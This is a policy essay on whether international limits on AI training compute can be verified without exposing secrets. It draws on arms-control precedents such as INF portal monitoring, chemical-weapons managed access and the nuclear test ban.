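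The missing signature still matters because inspectors have to see more without it. They can swab a centrifuge hall to learn what it has made without learning how its centrifuges work. When Brazil screened its centrifuges from IAEA inspectors in 2004 to protect their design, the two sides were able to agree on a way to check the plant without a full view of the machines. AI training leaves no such residue in a data center, so the evidence that best explains a past workload is its code, data and checkpoints, which are also the owner's most valuable secrets.

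### Does the dead zone include AI training?

Vaynman and Volpe predicted in 2023 that efforts to control AI would face "insurmountable challenges". They expected military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in source code. They also expected AI to spread so widely that states would refuse to disclose algorithms for fear of exposing other weapons and products.

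This forecast is about military AI systems, so it applies only indirectly to the reference case, which concerns the amount of compute used in training. An inspector checking whether a run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP does not need to know whether the finished model will guide a missile or answer customers' questions.

The appendix to their article comes closer, rating semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which puts them in the dead zone. But Vaynman and Volpe left both out of their 29 cases because neither is a weapon. They also warned that including such technologies would exaggerate support for their theory, since governments had hardly considered limiting them and had little reason to. The ratings show how the theory would classify AI chips, but they aren't based on any failed negotiation.

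*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026, War on the Rocks) places large training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology because they are conspicuous but hard to inspect without exposing other secrets. Inspectors checking a run against a threshold might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. From the answers, they could learn how quickly a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work.

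This middle position seems right for finding large clusters and measuring their size. But working out what a known cluster did last month looks much more like the biotechnology case.

Under a proposal in Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, governments would agree on which weights, code, training data and logs to share, with privacy protections, and would count only the compute each country uses for military AI. But to count it, inspectors would have to separate military from civilian work on the same kinds of chip, which Vaynman and Volpe expect to be the hardest distinction to make.

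### Inspections that answer one question

Negotiators have sometimes avoided the conflict by designing inspections that reveal very little. The neutron counts at former SS-20 bases were one example. The INF Treaty of 1987, which provided for those counts, also put inspectors at factory gates. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections anytime, anywhere. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials later decided they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might have seen stealth technology and radar.

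In the second round of talks the United States asked for continuous access to only one missile factory, with a sensor that would identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how this worked for about two decades under the INF Treaty and a later one. American inspectors outside a Russian factory could X-ray any container big enough to hold a banned missile, and Russian inspectors did the same job in Utah.

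The inspectors accepted that they would miss some violations. The arrangement succeeded partly because missiles are large and have to leave the factory through a gate. An AI model can leave on a storage drive, and nothing has to leave during a forbidden training run.

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets through managed access. Inspectors can reach any site, but the inspected state may lock documents and equipment in safes or cover sensitive machines. Vaynman and Volpe point out that governments had long inspected chemical plants for safety, so companies already knew how to admit officials without revealing trade secrets, and those companies helped negotiators write the rules. Chemical weapons were also isolated from most other military work.

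Managed access would suit some tasks at a data center. An operator could cover the labels on racks while inspectors counted chips, or keep inspectors out of offices. It would help less with checking past workloads, because the code and data an operator might cover are the evidence inspectors came to check. At a chemical plant, staff can cover a machine unrelated to the suspected weapon and still let inspectors test the product.

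Cryptography offers a possible way around this. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a state can run an agreed program on private data and show its rival the result, with assurance that it used the right program and the right data. For a compute limit, the procedure might be:

1. The operator submits hashes of its daily logs.
2. Both governments agree on a program that adds up the compute of each run in the logs.
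3. The operator runs the program and produces a mathematical proof that it did so correctly on the logs it had hashed.
4. The rival checks the proof and learns only whether any undeclared run exceeded the limit.

Like a hash, the proof cannot show that the logs are true or that they cover every chip, so inspectors would still need taps or sensors. The proof therefore does not establish the conclusion in Lawfare's article that the United States and China could verify each other's compliance without giving up their secrets.

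Choosing the right inspector might also reduce the risk. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. *AI needs trust*, from Australia's Lowy Institute, argues that a country with leading AI laboratories might go easy on its own companies or use inspections to copy a rival's methods. Australia has no such laboratories, though the article concedes that Beijing would not see an American ally as neutral. Iraq's experience shows that even a neutral body can fail to keep spies out.

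### What a narrow report still reveals

Daley doubts that limiting the reports will be enough. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips reports one number a day, the share of its chip-hours spent on declared training. The figure stays near 95% for 40 days, drops to 20% for a week and then recovers. A rival might conclude that hardware had failed or that engineers had restarted the run. After a year of reports, the rival could estimate how reliable the site was and how long its owner's experiments usually took. Satellite pictures, job advertisements and published papers would improve these estimates, and better AI systems could analyze the stored reports again years later.

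Less frequent reports would reveal less but give later warning. If the site reported only at the end of each month, a 90-day undeclared run could be a third complete before monitors received any figures about it. A statement that no undeclared run had exceeded the limit would leak much less than a daily percentage. Some of the exposure is deliberate, since the parties in the reference case want to tell each other when a large run is starting.

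Daley says monitors need a system with "filterability", meaning that it separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what it collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks of information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that a whole monitoring system could do the same against a hostile government.

His larger concern is that the problems make one another worse. A state that fears what its rival might infer will offer less data. The rival becomes less certain and asks for more access, which makes the state still more fearful. Better AI analysis might help monitors detect cheating, but it would also let them learn more from the same reports, so better monitoring could make agreement harder.

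### Technical obstacles and political ones

Panda and his co-author James McKeon expect the political obstacles that held back nuclear verification, both between governments and within them, to hold back AI verification too. They accept that technology also limited what nuclear inspectors could do. Panda and Chris LaRoche wrote a 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* on the problems with comparing AI to nuclear weapons, but Panda and McKeon think verification is one area where the comparison is still useful.

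The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, takes nearly the opposite view. It says nuclear limits came about largely because of technology, since rivals could not trust each other's promises until they had tools to check them.

The history of the nuclear test ban supports part of each claim, since better instruments helped produce a treaty but have not brought it into force. Scientists from several countries, known as the Group of Scientific Experts, spent two decades developing and testing methods that the treaty's monitoring system later used. Their work helped make a complete ban verifiable. But when negotiators had a text in 1996, they needed unanimous agreement and a single state blocked it, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly instead. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and China has not ratified it.

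Technical and political obstacles are also hard to separate in practice. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes an old argument about whether a state could hide an underground test by setting it off in a very large cavity to muffle the explosion. This was a real possibility, but how well it would work depended on the rock, the construction and whether radioactive gas escaped. Opponents of a test ban stressed the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treated any remaining chance of cheating as disqualifying, while supporters stressed how difficult the method would be.

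A compute limit would lead to the same dispute over scattered training runs, disguised power use and more efficient algorithms. These are real weaknesses, and people who opposed the treaty for other reasons could also use them to argue against it. Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification could reduce the doubt, but governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept.

Vaynman has since given more weight to politics. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* describes her 2026 book, which argues that uncertainty about domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. She uses this uncertainty to explain why some agreements have intrusive inspections and others have almost none. This is compatible with her earlier work, which argued that technology limits governments' choices but doesn't determine them.

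### Limiting behavior instead

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit use rather than possession. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which soldiers and doctors could observe, but did not ban making them.

An AI agreement of this kind might forbid cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids. Investigators would have to work out who carried out an attack, but nobody would have to inspect a data center. A rule is much weaker if breaking it leaves no visible evidence. The reported understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should control military decisions has this problem, because an attack ordered by a person may look the same as one ordered by software.

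Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states could respond only after the damage was done. This would defeat the purpose of the reference case, which is to give warning before a powerful model exists. Limits on behavior could operate alongside training declarations, covering the uses that the declarations do not.

### Evidence that would settle more of the dispute

Some of the disagreement depends on facts that companies and governments already know. If most of the largest training runs take place on campuses that do no military or intelligence work, inspecting those campuses would expose fewer secrets than one might expect given how widely AI is used. If the same buildings also routinely run work for intelligence agencies and weapons designers, the dead zone forecast looks much stronger. A treaty could also require separate sites for declared training, though this would leave some chips idle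 between runs.

Joint tests could directly measure the conflict between detection and secrecy. Suppose engineers ran a mixture of declared training, undeclared training, customer requests and simulated military work on a real cluster. One team would receive only the data a treaty would provide and try to find the undeclared runs. A second team, acting as spies, would use the same data and public information to try to reconstruct everything else. A comparison team would try to do the same from public information alone.

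The case for the dead zone would be much weaker, at least for declared sites, if the monitors found nearly every undeclared run and the spies did no better than the comparison team. But if every improvement in detection also helped the spies, Coe and Vaynman's problem would be as severe for AI as it was for air forces in the 1930s. Daley wants such tests to have disclosed funding, be repeated independently, and use threats agreed in advance so that opponents could not keep inventing new ones.

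Governments' later decisions would be evidence about politics. Panda and McKeon's view would gain support if Washington and Beijing rejected a system that had passed. Adoption soon after it passed would favor the Center for Humane Technology's view, though a change of leader or a frightening accident at about the same time could also explain it.

Past treaties may also help. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) begins to measure how intensive verification has been in different arms control agreements. A good measure would let researchers check whether inspections were more intrusive for technologies with few uses, and whether they became more intrusive after sensors improved or governments changed. But there are few treaties to compare, and they differ in many other ways.

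The Group of Scientific Experts had two decades to do its work. Daley thinks AI researchers would need much shorter rounds of testing, and that they could begin them in national or unofficial exercises before any government had agreed to a treaty.
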